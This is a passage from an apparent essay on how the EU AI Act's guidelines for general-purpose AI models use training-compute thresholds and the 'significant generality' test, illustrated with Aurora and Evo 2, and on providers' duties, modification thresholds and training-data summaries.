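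Neither measurement is decisive, because a model above the threshold can fall outside the rules if it lacks significant generality, and a smaller one can fall within them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines still don't define "significant generality", and lists weather modelling among the examples that probably fall outside the rules. Size alone would not settle whether the rules cover Aurora, for instance. It has 1.3 billion weights, and a recital of the Act treats one billion as a sign of generality, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

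Evo 2 shows how much the legal test can differ from the scientific idea. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token. With 40 billion weights and about 9 trillion letters of DNA, that comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, some 20 times the threshold. But the test also requires a model to produce text, images or video, and Evo 2 generates DNA, so it does not qualify. The test does not require evidence that a model's representation transfers, which is Zhao and Ting's standard for a foundation model.

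The rules place most of the responsibility on whoever trains the base model. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and adds further duties, according to the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation (law firm Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). For a model trained with 9 × 10²³ operations, that means more than 3 × 10²³. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of this, so few of the developers in the Hugging Face family trees would count as providers.

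Providers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on, which could make it easier to tell whether two foundation models learned from the same sources. The summary would not show which hospitals, banks or employers use a model, which researchers need to know to find the people whom every system fails. In their hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU already does for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users.
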